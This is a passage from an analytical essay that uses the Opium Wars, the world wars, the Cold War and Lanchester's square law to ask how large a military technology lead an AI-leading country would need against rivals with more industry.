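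Buying better weapons didn't save China from defeat by Japan. By 1894 China had two German-built battleships that were larger than any ship in the Japanese navy, and it still manufactured several times as much as Japan. Japan won their war within nine months. Its forces were better trained and under a single command, while most of China's regional fleets stayed out of the fighting. The two sides had similar technology and the smaller industrial power won easily, which fits Biddle's argument better than Kennedy's.

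### The Second World War

The Allies' advantage in weapons was even larger than their advantage in industry. The totals come from Harrison and cover each country's output while it was at war.

| Weapon | Allies | Axis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 370,000 | 144,000 | 2.6 |
| Artillery guns | 1,357,000 | 462,000 | 2.9 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 216,000 | 51,000 | 4.3 |
| Major naval vessels | 8,999 | 1,734 | 5.2 |

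Superior fighting skill nearly won World War II for the Axis. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the war into two phases. Until early 1942, Germany and Japan won with surprise, speed and better-led troops, despite much smaller economies than their enemies. When they failed to finish the war quickly, it became a contest of attrition, and production decided it. The western Allies couldn't make better soldiers than the Germans or Japanese, so they built up an advantage of about three to one in 1942 and 1943.

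The Allies needed time to turn their industry to arms production. Kennedy notes that American industry grew by more than 15% a year between 1940 and 1944, faster than at any time before or since, while arms rose from 2% of output in 1939 to 40% in 1943. A country with a large industrial base but few weapons can lose before its factories have made enough of them. France surrendered about six weeks after Germany attacked it in 1940, even though the British and French empires together had a larger economy than the Axis at the time.

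China's size again failed to protect it. China had a larger GDP than Japan and its colonies and about three times their population, but its economy disintegrated after Japan invaded in 1937. It survived mainly because Japan couldn't occupy all of it. The Soviet Union was also poor, yet it shifted 44% of its national income to the war in two years, more than any other major power did in that time. Harrison attributes this partly to central planning and to coercion that kept food moving from farms to cities. He notes that, judging by every earlier case, the Soviet economy should have collapsed when Germany attacked in 1941.

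In *How the war was won*, O'Brien argues that World War II was mainly a contest of air and sea power, though many historians treat the huge land battles between Germany and the Soviet Union as decisive. He argues that the Allies destroyed over half of the Axis' equipment before it reached a traditional battlefield. They bombed factories, sank ships carrying fuel and materials, and cut the railways that took finished weapons to the front. Many German and Japanese aircraft were also lost on the way to their units, often because fuel shortages had shortened their pilots' training.

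Countries' spending supports O'Brien's argument. In 1943 and 1944, aircraft, ships and their equipment made up 83% of arms output in Japan, 74% in the United States and about 65% in both Germany and Britain. Only the Soviet Union, at 33%, spent most of its effort on land forces. Germany lost about 2,000 tanks and 10,000 guns in the Battle of Stalingrad, which O'Brien points out was little compared with a year's production.

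In *World War II*, a review of O'Brien's book, Harrison (2015) accepts much of this but thinks it undervalues soldiers and territory. Germany lost 800,000 men at Stalingrad. If it had defeated the Soviet Union, it could have put far more into the war against Britain and the United States. Airfields and factories also need land, which soldiers have to hold. Harrison concludes that no single front or type of weapon was decisive.

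That seems the better view, and the dispute matters less for Kennedy's thesis than it may seem. Building thousands of heavy bombers took even more industry than equipping infantry, so O'Brien is describing a different use of industrial mass. His account does imply that counting a country's factories can be misleading, since an enemy may stop them from getting materials or delivering what they make. An industrial explosion would depend on power stations, ports and chip plants that an enemy could attack in the same way.

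Inventions made during World War II arrived too late or in too small numbers to save the losing side. Germany built about 6,000 ballistic missiles and the first jet fighters to enter service, but neither stopped the Allied advance. The atomic bomb was a far bigger leap, but by the time it was ready, the Allies had already defeated Germany and destroyed most of Japan's navy. Making the bomb also took industry on an enormous scale. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of them building and running plants to produce uranium and plutonium.

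### The Cold War

The Soviet Union overtook the United States in steel in the early 1970s. By the late 1980s it was making around 160 million tonnes a year, compared with about 90 million in the United States. The index that Beckley criticises, which includes steel, energy use and troops, ranked the Soviet Union as the stronger country for most of this period.

The Soviet Union was much weaker in electronics. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to copy IBM's computers instead of developing their own designs further, so they were always working on an older generation. By 1987 the country had about 200,000 personal computers, while Americans had more than 25 million. Nikolai Ogarkov, the head of the Soviet general staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that modern military power depended on computers, and that the Soviet defence ministry didn't have one in every office.

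The closest thing to a battlefield test came in Lebanon in June 1982. Israel, using American aircraft and its own electronics, destroyed most of Syria's Soviet-made air-defence missiles in the Bekaa Valley and shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft. It lost no aircraft in air combat. Israeli pilots were also much better trained, so electronics don't fully explain the result.

In the Cold War, the United States was richer than the Soviet Union and had both more industry and better technology, so the outcome isn't clear evidence that quality beats mass. By Bairoch's estimates, the United States had 31.5% of world manufacturing in 1980 and the Soviet Union about 15%. The Soviet Union was ahead only in goods such as steel. The two countries also never fought each other directly, and the Soviet Union broke up for political as well as economic reasons.

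Steel output was a good measure of military potential in 1914 but not in 1980. China makes about 12 times as much steel as the United States, but its shortage of advanced AI chips is a closer parallel to Soviet weakness. The parallel is limited because the Soviet Union couldn't mass-produce decent consumer electronics, while China makes most of the world's. To repeat the Cold War, the United States would also have to keep its technological lead for decades, far longer than an AI lead of six to 12 months.

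### How large an AI lead would have to be

In both world wars, the main opponents had roughly similar technology, and the side with greater numbers won once neither could win quickly. In the Opium Wars, the technological gap was so wide that numbers hardly mattered. An AI leader with fewer factories than its rivals would need a technological lead closer to the one in the Opium Wars.

The English engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War how much better a smaller force has to be. Suppose each side's losses depend on how many weapons the enemy has and how effective each one is. Two forces of sizes N₁ and N₂, whose weapons have effectiveness e₁ and e₂, are evenly matched when

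e₁ × N₁² = e₂ × N₂²

The numbers are squared because an outnumbered side fires fewer shots and also has more enemies shooting at each of its weapons. A country with a third as many ships as its enemy would need each ship to be nine times as effective to match it, and a country with a fifth as many would need each to be 25 times as effective. Real battles often depart from this rule. If the larger side can bring only part of its force into action at once, as was true of China in 1840, the smaller side needs less of an advantage in effectiveness.

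A technological gap can also be measured in years of progress. Aschenbrenner puts the coalition's lead in the Gulf War at 20 to 30 years. Britain's lead in the Opium Wars was about a century, since China in 1830 had less industry per person than Britain had in 1750, and many Chinese guns resembled European ones from the seventeenth century. To turn a short AI lead into a gap of that size, AI would have to speed up military technology by a factor equal to the gap divided by the lead, both in years.

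| Gap to reproduce | Speed-up needed with a 12-month lead | Speed-up needed with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf War, 20 to 30 years | 20 to 30 times | 40 to 60 times |
| Opium Wars, about 100 years | 100 times | 200 times |

Aschenbrenner imagines a century of military progress in less than a decade, or a little over ten times the normal speed. At that speed, a one-year lead would equal somewhat more than ten years of normal progress, and a three-year lead a little more than thirty. The gap in the Gulf War was about twice the one-year figure. In Kokotajlo's example, technology advances at 100 times the normal speed for six months, which gives 50 years of normal progress. That is more than the gap in the Gulf War but only half the gap in the Opium Wars.

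These speed-ups are also too low if the leader has to build the weapons after designing them. The *Nemesis* and its guns already existed when Britain sent them to China. If an AI leader with a 12-month lead needed six months to produce its first useful batch, it would have to invent twice as fast to get the same advantage. It would also face an enemy with nuclear weapons, and China had nothing equivalent in 1839.

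AI could therefore produce a technological lead as large as Britain's in the Opium Wars only if it sped up invention about a hundredfold and factories could keep up. A smaller lead might still be enough against a rival with only slightly more industry, particularly if better planning also helped the leader use its forces well.

### Why the record supports only weak conclusions

Wars between industrial powers are rare, and the two biggest involved mostly the same countries. If there had been 14 such wars and the side with more industry had won 11 of them, that side's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 95%, even if the wars were all independent.

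The rule that mass wins when technology is similar, and quality wins when the gap is large, is also easy to fit to events afterwards. If the smaller side wins, one can say the gap must have been large. The Korean War is hard to reconcile with the rule whether the gap was large or small. From 1950 to 1953, China fought the United States and its allies to a stalemate with far less industry, almost no navy and much worse weapons. American leaders chose not to use nuclear weapons or attack China itself, so the result depended on what each side was willing to risk as well as on its industry and weapons.

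Countries also choose when to fight. A government that can see it will lose usually gives in, so wars are more evenly matched than the average rivalry. Looking only at wars therefore understates how well any measure of strength predicts who prevails, because many of the disputes it would predict correctly ended without fighting.

No known war was fought while one side's industry was doubling every year or two. Even at its record pace in the Second World War, American industry would have taken about five years to double its output, so prewar shares of industrial output remained a reasonable guide to what each side could produce. In an industrial explosion, a country could have a third as many factories as its rival when a crisis began and just as many two years later.
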